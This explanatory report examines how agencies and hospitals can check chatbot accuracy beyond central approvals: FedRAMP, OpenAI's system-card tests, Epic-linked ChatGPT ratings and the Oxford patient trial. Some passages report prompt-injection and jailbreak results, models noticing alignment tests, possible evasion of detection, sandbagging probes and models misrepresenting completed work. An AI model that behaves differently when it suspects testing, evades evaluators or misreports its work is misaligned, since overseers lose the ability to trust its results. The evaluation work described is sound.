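FedRAMP reviews whether a cloud service protects the information that agencies put into it. FedRAMP's draft framework for prioritising new technologies names three properties of that information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read the information. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered it, not that it is true. Availability means staff can reach it when they need it. A service could satisfy all three even if its chatbot told an employee the wrong retirement date.

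The draft states that authorisation does not certify the quality of what a service does. A 2024 White House memorandum likewise describes FedRAMP's primary purpose as helping agencies choose cloud services with suitable protection for their information. The Moderate level allows staff to use ChatGPT Enterprise with controlled unclassified information, but it is not a measure of how often the answers are right.

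FedRAMP once planned to consider AI benchmarks when deciding which services to review first. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, dropped the benchmarks in favour of model cards, documents in which makers describe their own models (GSA, 2024). FedRAMP's later criteria for fast-tracking chat services include single sign-on, separation of customers' data and proof of demand from agencies.

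Even after FedRAMP certifies a system, an agency must complete its own authorisation before using it, under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June. According to FedRAMP's guidance, an agency official then accepts the risk of that particular use, including the settings, the information staff enter and any connections to other software. In May 2026 the programme replaced the word "authorization" with "certification". Dan Chandler, a FedRAMP engineer quoted by Secureframe, said that a certification is "not a blanket approval" for any use an agency likes.

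### What the maker and governments tested

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, including the tests the developer ran before release. Much of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concerns help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but some of the tests are relevant to office work.

OpenAI measured hallucinations using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Sol made slightly fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These conversations are harder than usual by design, so a benefits office can't use the result to estimate what share of Sol's answers will be wrong. On HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' tasks, Sol scored 60.5 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. This is encouraging for HHS's clinical work, but it isn't evidence that Sol can handle the department's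 own payment rules.

OpenAI tested Sol in conditions closer to ordinary use with a method it calls deployment simulation. It had Sol write a new final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated grader to look for problems. From this it predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that Sol would conceal its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often. When OpenAI checked its simulations against GPT-5.5's real record, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct such as concealed uncertainty.

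The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data, and OpenAI excluded conversations with images. Federal staff may ask quite different questions. An agency could still use the method by running its staff's past questions through a new model.

Prompt injection matters to any office that connects a chatbot to its files or email. Sol resisted nearly all the known attacks that OpenAI placed in material from such connections. It resisted 91% of a stronger set of attacks aimed at web search and calls to other software, compared with about 70% for GPT-5.4. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so 91% is a weak guarantee for a tool that can send messages or change records.

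OpenAI also gave early access to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI tested the model's hacking ability, its willingness to sabotage safety research and the strength of its safeguards. In every round of testing, AISI found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many forbidden hacking requests. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

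Less is public about the American tests. OpenAI's card contains no results from CAISI. Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* reports that the June executive order lets makers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, and that officials hope to find threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. CAISI may have tested for more than these threats, but nothing published shows that it checked answers to the questions federal staff ask.

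That leaves an agency with the following work:

| Question | What central reviews offer | What the agency has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service protect our information? | FedRAMP's evidence about the supplier | Its own settings, accounts and connections |
| Are answers about our rules correct? | General tests of accuracy | Real staff questions, with experts marking the answers |
| Does the model abstain when our documents lack the answer? | A predicted fall in concealed uncertainty | Questions that its documents cannot answer |
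| Can a document mislead the model? | Tests with known attacks | Instructions planted in the kinds of files it receives |
| Do staff notice wrong answers? | Nothing specific to its staff | A pilot in which some drafts contain known errors |

These questions arise even for an ordinary drafting tool that doesn't count as high-impact AI. FedRAMP's guidance says a service must still do the work agencies need. It suggests a short pilot with harmless information where this would reduce uncertainty, and advises agencies to decide beforehand who will take part, how long it will last and what conditions would stop it.

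### When a model recognises a test

Test questions often look artificial, and a model may behave differently when it detects this. OpenAI compares the problem to testing a model on questions that were in its training data, because in both cases a good result may not carry over to real use.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for deception by AI models, read the reasoning that Sol writes before it answers. In 16% of samples, the reasoning mentioned that Sol might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure for an earlier version of GPT-5.5 was 43%. Apollo could count only suspicions that the model wrote down, so the drop may mean that Sol suspects a test less often or only that it writes the suspicion down less often.

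METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also saw substantial awareness of the test environment in the model. It warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model has done this, since finding out would take deep access to the maker's internal systems. A federal agency is unlikely to get that access just by buying ChatGPT.

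Other evidence suggests that test recognition may have a limited effect on results. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in roughly 70% of samples. In another, Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer badly deliberately, but its accuracy did not drop. A model that recognises a test also still can't supply a permit fee it never learned. Recognition is more likely to distort results where the model has some choice, such as whether to admit uncertainty or refuse a request.

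An agency can reduce the problem by testing with real questions, including misspelled and half-finished ones. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about tests when it replayed real conversations, but much more in some artificial tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

### When the model changes after approval

On 6 August, less than a month after the public release, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The earlier versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the versions by month to distinguish them. Federal staff use the Enterprise plan, so the announcement does not show that their model changed that day, but the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" can refer to two different models.

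The August version of Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which covered medical, legal and financial topics. But it did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users and said it would investigate the difference. On HealthBench Professional, the August version scored 54.0, down from 60.5 for the July version. The drop may reflect a lower reasoning level rather than a worse model, so agencies have good reason to test at the level their staff will use.

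After an update, the evidence about the supplier's data centres and access controls may well still be valid, but anything that depends on the model needs retesting, including accuracy, abstention, refusals, resistance to prompt injection and any guardrail that runs on the same model. The agency's standing instructions also need checking, because a new version may follow them differently. FedRAMP monitors suppliers continuously, but only for whether they still meet its requirements, and it tells agencies that this does not replace their own monitoring.

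It helps to compare the versions question by question. Suppose the old version got 20 of an agency's 500 test questions wrong and the new one gets only 10 wrong, but 4 of those 10 are questions the old version answered correctly. Staff who had learned to trust the answers to those 4 questions will now get wrong ones. Here too, each question needs several tries, or chance variation may look like an effect of the update.

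Version pinning gives an agency time to test a new version of the model before staff use it. The agency sets its software to use one dated version, which newer versions don't replace automatically. Staff keep using the old version during testing, and the agency can switch back to it if something goes wrong. Pinning is easiest through an API. With a finished product such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the supplier may control the timing of updates, so the agency would have to negotiate for advance notice and a period in which both versions are available.

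An agency that pins an old model version also keeps its errors, and makers eventually retire old versions. Even a pinned model can start giving different answers if the supplier changes the search tool or the checks around it.

Offices will need to retest regularly as new models arrive. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* describes an agreement, announced in September 2026, under which OpenAI already offers a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT before the deal. GSA lists a 50% discount on usage and no minimum order, so a small office can start without a large purchase, and perhaps without much planning for tests.

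### How far an agency can rely on central approval

The case for central approval is strong where every agency needs the same evidence, since it would be wasteful for a hundred agencies to inspect the same data centre. GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP's newer process had cut security authorisation from months to a few weeks. Central testers also get more access than a single office could. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and it let AISI see the exact wording of its safety policies and the reasoning of the system that enforces them.

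Speed also matters because staff without an official chatbot may paste government information into a personal one. In IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, GSA argues that agencies need safe, compliant tools now rather than years from now, and says it ensures that agencies document and review their uses of these tools. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replies in the same article that the administration has given no clear guidance on how agencies should bring AI into their work.

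FedRAMP approval is not specific to a task. An agency can use the same ChatGPT Enterprise account to shorten a press release or to draft a letter refusing someone a benefit, and the FedRAMP evidence is the same for both. That evidence comes from a security review, so an agency can't rely on it to show that the letter applies benefits law correctly.

The local test can be small. Asking 200 real questions three times each, with five minutes to mark each answer, takes 50 hours of an expert's time. If no answer is wrong, the failure rate on similar questions is below about 1.5% by the rule of three. That may be good enough for first drafts that a caseworker checks, but probably not for letters that are sent without review. Agencies that follow the same rules, such as those on federal travel, could share the questions and the marking, as they already share FedRAMP's security evidence.

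## ChatGPT connected to hospital records: what physicians' ratings show

Hospitals that buy ChatGPT start with more evidence about its answers than federal agencies do. In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for hospitals and other health organisations, to patients' electronic records and reported that physicians had rated 99.1% of the answers safe. These ratings concern the kind of work hospitals want the tool for, but OpenAI published very little about how it obtained them, so it is hard to use them to estimate the error rate at any one hospital.

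### What the link can read

The records are in Epic, which holds data on more than 325 million patients, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Each hospital has to turn on the link to ChatGPT, so it covers only some of those patients.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* lists what clinicians can ask about, including clinical notes, medications, conditions, visits, hospital stays and laboratory results. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and sees only the charts they already had permission to open. The link is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot use it to change a record, place an order or message a patient. A mistake in a summary therefore affects care only if somebody acts on it.

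A doctor preparing for an appointment might ask ChatGPT what has changed since the patient's last visit, or whether a specialist has recommended anything new. ChatGPT gathers the relevant entries, writes a summary and cites the parts of the chart it used. Clinicians can ask these questions in ChatGPT or, at some hospitals, without leaving Epic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

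UCSF Health was the pilot partner. Its chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, said at the launch that the technology "has the potential" to save time and that frontline teams were helping to validate it. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reported that it had already saved time, but OpenAI's announcement contains no results from the pilot. The other launch partners were AdventHealth, Baylor Scott & White Health, Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

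### What OpenAI published about the ratings

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) covers the launch evidence in two short paragraphs. Physicians evaluated answers in 27 clinical use cases, including pre-visit review, clinical timelines, medication review and handoff summaries for the next clinician. Across 4,363 ratings, they rated 99.1% of responses safe.

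In a separate evaluation, OpenAI also reported that more than 93% of responses had "good" or better accuracy. Physicians reviewed hundreds of answers in two rounds, to questions based on large US healthcare datasets, and the share was above 93% for each of the five data sources tested. On the same day, OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to nine public sources, such as PubMed for medical research and DailyMed for drug labels. TechTarget reported the 93% as if it also described answers about patients' records, for which the announcement gives no accuracy figure.

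A safe answer can be inaccurate. If ChatGPT reports that it found no recent potassium result when there is one in the chart, a physician might well rate the answer safe because the treating doctor will probably check the chart. A summary that puts an old operation in the wrong year may also do no harm. A hospital that wants reliable summaries therefore needs the ratings for both safety and accuracy.

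In the announcement, OpenAI does not explain how it chose the cases, whether the charts belonged to real patients, or what made a response "safe". It also does not report how many physicians rated each response, how often they agreed, or which model wrote the responses. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties, but it does not identify those who rated these responses. Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* also notes that the launch included no full protocol, detailed breakdown of errors or independent clinical validation.

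It would be especially useful to know whether the raters read the charts, because a physician who sees only a summary can notice a dangerous dose but can't tell that it leaves out a blood thinner.

### What 4,363 ratings can establish

If 99.1% of 4,363 ratings were "safe", about 39 were not. Assuming the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share rated unsafe is roughly 0.6% to 1.2%.

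The ratings probably weren't independent. If three physicians rated each response, there were about 1,454 responses. The 39 unsafe ratings could then have come from 13 responses that all three physicians thought unsafe, or from 39 responses that only one physician thought unsafe. At least one physician would have objected to 0.9% of responses in the first case and 2.7% in the second. In the second case, the physician who objected may have been the only one of the three who knew the drug.

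Ratings may also resemble each other within a use case, because ChatGPT may find medication review harder than writing a timeline. Statisticians allow for such grouping by dividing the number of ratings by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings in each group, and ρ measures how alike the ratings within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 27 use cases, m averages about 162, so even a small ρ has a large effect:

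| Assumption | Effective number of ratings | 95% interval for unsafe ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings are independent | 4,363 | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Three ratings per response, ρ = 0.5 | about 2,180 | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| 162 ratings per use case, ρ = 0.05 | about 480 | 0.3% to 2.2% |

These values of ρ are only illustrations, since calculating the real ones would take the individual ratings.

A hospital that wants ChatGPT only for medication review needs the results for that use case. If the unsafe ratings were spread evenly, each of the 27 use cases had one or two. If they all came from a single use case with 162 ratings, 24% of its ratings were unsafe and the other 26 use cases had none. Even a use case with no unsafe ratings could have a true unsafe rate of nearly 2%, by the rule of three.

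None of these corrections accounts for kinds of patients missing from the sample. If one patient in 1,000 has had a particular transplant, a random sample of 500 charts has about a 61% chance of including no such patient. These patients tend to have long charts and unusual combinations of drugs, so results from other patients are a poor guide to them. On the other hand, OpenAI may have deliberately picked difficult charts, in which case ChatGPT would do better than 99.1% in routine work. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the cases, a hospital can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low for its own patients.

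### From an unsafe rating to a harmed patient

An unsafe answer harms a patient only if a clinician believes it and acts on it, and the action makes the patient worse off. Suppose 90 of 10,000 summaries are unsafe, clinicians notice the problem in 80% of those, and one in six of the rest leads to harm. Then 18 unsafe summaries go unnoticed and three patients are harmed. The 80% and one-in-six rates are invented, but US veterans' hospitals have some experience with whether clinicians catch such errors.

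Clinicians probably catch some types of error more often than others. A doctor can see a wrong dose on the screen and question it, but has to open the chart to find an allergy that the response left out. The tool is attractive largely because it lets doctors spend less time in the chart. OpenAI tells clinicians to review the source record before relying on a response. A doctor who reread the whole chart every time would catch most omissions but save little time.

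The 99.1% also can't show whether ChatGPT makes care safer or more dangerous, because clinicians who read charts in a hurry miss things too. To find out, physicians would have to rate clinicians' own summaries of the same charts, ideally without knowing which ones ChatGPT wrote.

### Earlier ratings and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI had reported a similar result in April 2026 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for individual clinicians that has no access to Epic. Before its release, physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses "safe and accurate", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechTarget. If each conversation counted as one response, about 28 responses did not receive that rating.

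Questions from daily work are more realistic than questions written for a test, but physicians with a real question may not recognise a wrong answer, and these physicians were OpenAI's own advisers. The lower figure for the Epic link came from different tasks and rating criteria, so it doesn't show that access to records made ChatGPT less safe.

OpenAI's models get far lower scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases built from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. In each case, the model writes the next reply, and an automated grader marks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

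A reply earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, so a short, correct reply can lose points for leaving something out. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong or dangerous. The cases are also harder than ordinary work. About a third are deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and OpenAI included difficult conversations at 3.5 times their usual frequency. These differences explain how OpenAI can consistently report 99% in one test and 59 in another. They also make the comparison with physicians weak evidence of how the two would compare in a normal clinic.

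OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it, but it released the cases, so others can run them too. *InclusionMed* (2026), by a collaboration of the same name, gives results for 22 models from several companies. Each model answered all 525 cases eight times, which produced 4,200 grades per model. That is nearly as many as the ratings for the Epic link, but the grades cover only 525 different cases.

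Scores varied considerably by specialty and skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology but 56.5 in paediatrics, and 82.0 in patient communication but 56.3 in medical calculation. The ten models that ranked highest overall all scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. Their safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5, the widest spread of the six skills. A children's hospital that needs help calculating doses would learn little from a model's overall score. *InclusionMed* recommends using scores by specialty and skill to shortlist models, then validating the chosen one in the setting where clinicians will use it.

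### When ChatGPT can also act

The Epic link only lets ChatGPT read hospital records, but a newer way of using ChatGPT with them does not have that limit. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published in November, describes agents that click, type and move between applications as staff would. An agent could copy information from a patient's record into an insurer's website to request approval for a scan. Hospitals can decide which steps need a person's approval, restrict what agents can open, and keep a log of what they did.

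OpenAI again reported physicians' ratings, here of GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks from a clinician's inbox. Reviewers rated its actions clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks, and physicians found it "very" or "extremely" helpful in 93% of 646 assessments (Pennic, 2026, in *HLTH26*). In one task, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records and drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver. It left the message unsent and the chart note unsigned, so a clinician still had to approve both.

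One per cent of 325 tasks is about three. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2% to 2.7%, so this result is much less precise than the one for the Epic link. The evidence also covers drafts that wait for a clinician. A hospital that lets an agent send messages by itself would remove the step that made those drafts fairly safe.

Completing a whole task correctly is harder than avoiding unsafe actions. *PhysicianBench* (2026), by Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, tested 12 agents in a working records system on 100 tasks taken from real consultations. The best agents completed 46% of the tasks, and completed 28% reliably over several attempts.

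Those results date from May, and the collaboration behind *InclusionMed* has since run newer models on the same tasks. The ten highest-ranked models failed 912 of about 6,700 checkpoints, or 14%. A task has 6.7 checkpoints on average, and failing any one fails the task, so small error rates add up. If failures were independent, a model that passed 86% of checkpoints would complete about 37% of tasks. The true share is probably higher, because failures tend to concentrate in the hardest tasks.

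### When US law treats the software as a medical device

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or clinical guidelines.
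- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single recommendation. Under the revised guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

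A chart summary written for a doctor, with links to the notes behind it, can fit the exemption. The same model would fall outside it if a company offered it for reading X-rays or advising patients directly about treatment, because legal status depends on the purpose for which the company offers the software. Urgent decisions are also a problem, because a doctor who has to act within minutes may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

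Links to the chart help a doctor check what a summary includes but not find what it leaves out, so software can meet the fourth condition and still omit an important fact. The FDA also doesn't check the accuracy of exempt software before it goes on sale, which leaves the hospital to check it.

### What a hospital can learn from its own charts

Before the Epic link existed, leaders at several of the launch partners had described what they wanted from AI. AdventHealth's chief AI officer, Robert Purinton, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare* that an early pilot with about 1,500 business users was meant to show the risks and how well the hospital group could monitor the system. AdventHealth then chose the healthcare version for clinical work because it was more secure. Managers at Cedars-Sinai were concerned about accuracy, so they gave staff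 training the same priority as access, and more than 1,000 employees have had the training (Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai trains more than 1,000 employees in AI*). Health-system leaders quoted in Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* asked more generally for good governance, clean data and cybersecurity.

These conditions are sensible, but a hospital could meet all of them without knowing how often the summaries are wrong. OpenAI's setup instructions tell hospitals to try the link on synthetic records before connecting it to real ones. This tests whether the connection works, but it doesn't measure the error rate on real charts, which are usually messier than invented ones and may contain years of copied notes and contradictory medication lists.

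The setup also differs between hospitals. The records ChatGPT can retrieve depend on how each hospital has configured Epic, which types of record it has approved for the link, and what the individual clinician is allowed to see. If a hospital hasn't approved the type of record that holds outside specialists' letters, a summary may leave them out without warning. The same model could then write a complete summary at one hospital and an incomplete one at another, and OpenAI could not detect this from its own ratings.

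A hospital could test medication review on 300 random recent charts and another 100 from patients whose charts are likely to cause trouble, such as transplant recipients. It should report the two groups separately because combining them would distort the estimate for ordinary patients. Two clinicians would read each chart before seeing the summary, then independently mark the summary's errors and omissions, using a written definition of "unsafe". At 20 minutes per chart for each clinician, the review would take about 270 hours, which is a lot for a small hospital but manageable for a large chain. If none of the 300 random charts produced an unsafe summary, the true rate for similar charts would be below about 1%.

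After launch, hospitals mostly measure time and use. Boston Children's focuses on hours saved. AdventHealth reports an 80% reduction in administrative work, based on timestamps in the record system (Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Timestamps are better evidence of time saved than staff estimates, but they don't measure accuracy, and a doctor can also finish quickly by accepting a wrong summary.

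Even measured time savings depend on what the hospital counts. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center studied a different tool, built into Epic, that drafts replies to patients' messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that replies were 29.5% faster when clinicians used the drafts. But clinicians had to review every draft they opened, including those they didn't use, and response times across all messages rose by 8.6% after the medical center introduced the tool.

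## The Oxford trial: how results change when patients use the chatbot

When physicians rate a chatbot's answers, as they did for OpenAI's link to Epic, they don't see what a worried patient would have typed or how the patient would have acted on the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied both in a randomised trial with members of the public, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Three language models nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them medical cases directly, but people who used the same models on the same cases usually failed to name one.

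### The trial

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, and gave each person one of ten scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives as examples a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

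The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth could use any source they liked, and mostly used Google. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full text of each scenario. The table combines heise online's figures with those in a Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

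| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using other means | 47% | about 43% |

The chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions. Most press reports said that the chatbots were "no better" than a web search, which is accurate only for the level of care.

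Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the disease, since a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what the disease is called. Much of the problem with this choice was in the models themselves, which chose wrongly in about 44% of cases even when given every fact. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, quoted in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, thinks this is because models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the judgement doctors acquire through practice. An ordinary launch test with doctors' cases would have revealed this weakness, but it would have given a very misleading picture of how well people could identify a condition with the chatbot's help.

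Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did with a chatbot's help. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with the participants' results. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model did better on the exam questions than participants did with its help. In some, the model scored above 80% and the participants below 20%.

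### How the conversations failed

Many participants left out facts that the model needed. One described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't typed in the location and frequency of the pain, which were given in the scenario and would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told CNA Lifestyle that knowing which details matter takes a good deal of experience. The participants didn't have the years of training that doctors get in this.

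Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. Both descriptions were accurate, so it's hard to blame the user for the wrong advice.

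Some errors came from the models alone. One model told a participant to call an emergency number that had too few digits to be a real phone number.

Even when the model named a correct condition, participants often didn't give it as their answer. According to heise online, the models named a correct condition in 65% to 73% of the chats, but at most 34.5% of participants answered with one. So at most about half of the people who had seen a correct condition reported it. The models tended to mix good suggestions with bad ones, and participants had trouble telling them apart.

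CNA Lifestyle reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users. But the researchers studied only around 30 conversations in detail. If the estimate rests on those, the true share could be between about 30% and 70%. Bean questions whether users should have to know which symptoms to mention, since a doctor would ask. A hospital that accepts this argument should count a missing fact as the chatbot's failure whenever a reasonable follow-up question would have revealed it.

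### Splitting the gap into steps

It would help a deployer to know how much of the fall from 95% to 34% a better question set could have predicted. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate this. They started from the conditions of the original test and changed one at a time:

| Who wrote the question | Form of the exchange | Who gave the final answer | Right condition | Drop in points |
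|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | The model | 95% | |
| Participants | One message | The model | 83% | 12 |
| Participants | Several turns | The model | 64% | 19 |
| Participants | Several turns | The participant | 34% | 30 |

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that it was somewhat misleading to say the models in the trial did far better "alone", because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. Her objection has merit, since the models' score fell from 95% to 83% when the questions were in participants' own words, even before any conversation began.

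That conversation made things worse is more surprising, because over several turns a model can ask for missing information. These models evidently didn't do this well. The resulting 64% is close to the share of chats in which the models named a correct condition, which heise online reports as 65% to 73%.

Raman and colleagues call the first two differences "task assumptions". A developer who tests on doctors' single-message questions assumes that patients will write in much the same way. A deployer can check this from conversations alone, by comparing a sample of real ones with the test questions. If they differ, the deployer can build a better question set. In this trial, a better set would have accounted for 31 of the 61 points.

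The other 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answer. Raman and colleagues call assumptions about this "outcome assumptions". An ordinary benchmark treats the model's answer as the final decision, but in the trial the participant made the decision. Measuring that decision requires a behavioural experiment or a randomised trial, because a set of questions and model answers doesn't include it.

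The size of each step depends on the order of the steps. Suppose Raman and colleagues had first spread the doctors' wording over several turns, and the models had scored 80%. Conversation would then have accounted for 15 points and participants' wording for 16, instead of 19 and 12. The total would still have been 31, because the start and end points are the same. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the split as a rough ranking of what to test first. They also warn that the figures come from one trial and may not apply elsewhere.

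Raman and colleagues measured the remaining 30 points on conversations that had already gone fairly badly, and people might have ignored fewer right answers after a clearer exchange. Their analysis also covers only naming conditions. For the level of care, the total fall was about 12 points, and nobody has divided it into steps.

Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. A hospital would first compare the benchmark's conditions with its own, then test the model on a sample of its patients' messages and fix what it can. It would pay for a study of how patients act on the advice only after these steps, and would limit that study to the assumptions that matter most. This order is sensible because the early stages are cheap and may rule a chatbot out. They also propose a standard form to help with the comparison, the BenchmarkCard, on which a test's designers state who wrote the questions,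 whether the exchange has several turns and who makes the decision. They have not yet shown that the form improves choices.

### When trained staff like the advice

Health workers may be better able than the public to tell good advice from bad. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The 21 community health workers had a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and could then revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, and afterwards rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The model's comments never affected the patient's treatment.

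The workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed what they prescribed in 54%. But the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often (about 36% of the time instead of 38%), but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless (about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8).

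Laboratory results gave a check that didn't rest on anyone's opinion. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The researchers could then see whether the model's comments had led workers to test the right people:

- **Malaria:** workers dropped 30 tests that would have been negative, which was a real saving, and one that would have been positive.
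- **Anaemia:** they added 27 tests, of which one was positive.
- **Urinary tract infection:** they added 15 tests, of which one was positive.

Abaluck and colleagues note that the yield for anaemia was 3.7%, well below the 11% they got by testing symptomatic patients generally, and take this as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy. But with only 27 tests, the true yield could be as high as 19%. The firmer result is that the extra tests did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

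Users can misapply a chatbot's advice when making a decision. In one case, the model told a worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

The workers also did not filter the advice very well. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

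A clinic that relied on staff reports would have learned little about the model's errors. Workers reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, but in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 56% agreed that the model's responses had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers reported so few errors during visits partly because each report required a written explanation.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about ratings by doctors who haven't met the patient. Academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients, mostly ones where the treating physician had seen serious problems or a large change between versions. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Much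 of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended. The academics had more training and may have been right, but the treating physicians had talked to these patients and may have had a better idea of who would keep taking the pills.

These results come from a prototype in two clinics, outside the malaria season, with workers who knew that their plans would not be carried out, so they don't show that AI advice is useless to health workers. But workers called the advice helpful in 95% of visits, and expert reviewers preferred the revised plans, even though the use of tests and treatment improved little or not at all.

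### Old models and invented patients

All three models in the Oxford trial are now out of date. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had phased out the version tested, and that its newer models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions addresses one of the main failures in the transcripts, so a repeat of the trial today would probably give better figures. It is hard to guess how much better, because follow-up questions help a model get the facts but do less to help a person pick the right suggestion from the reply.

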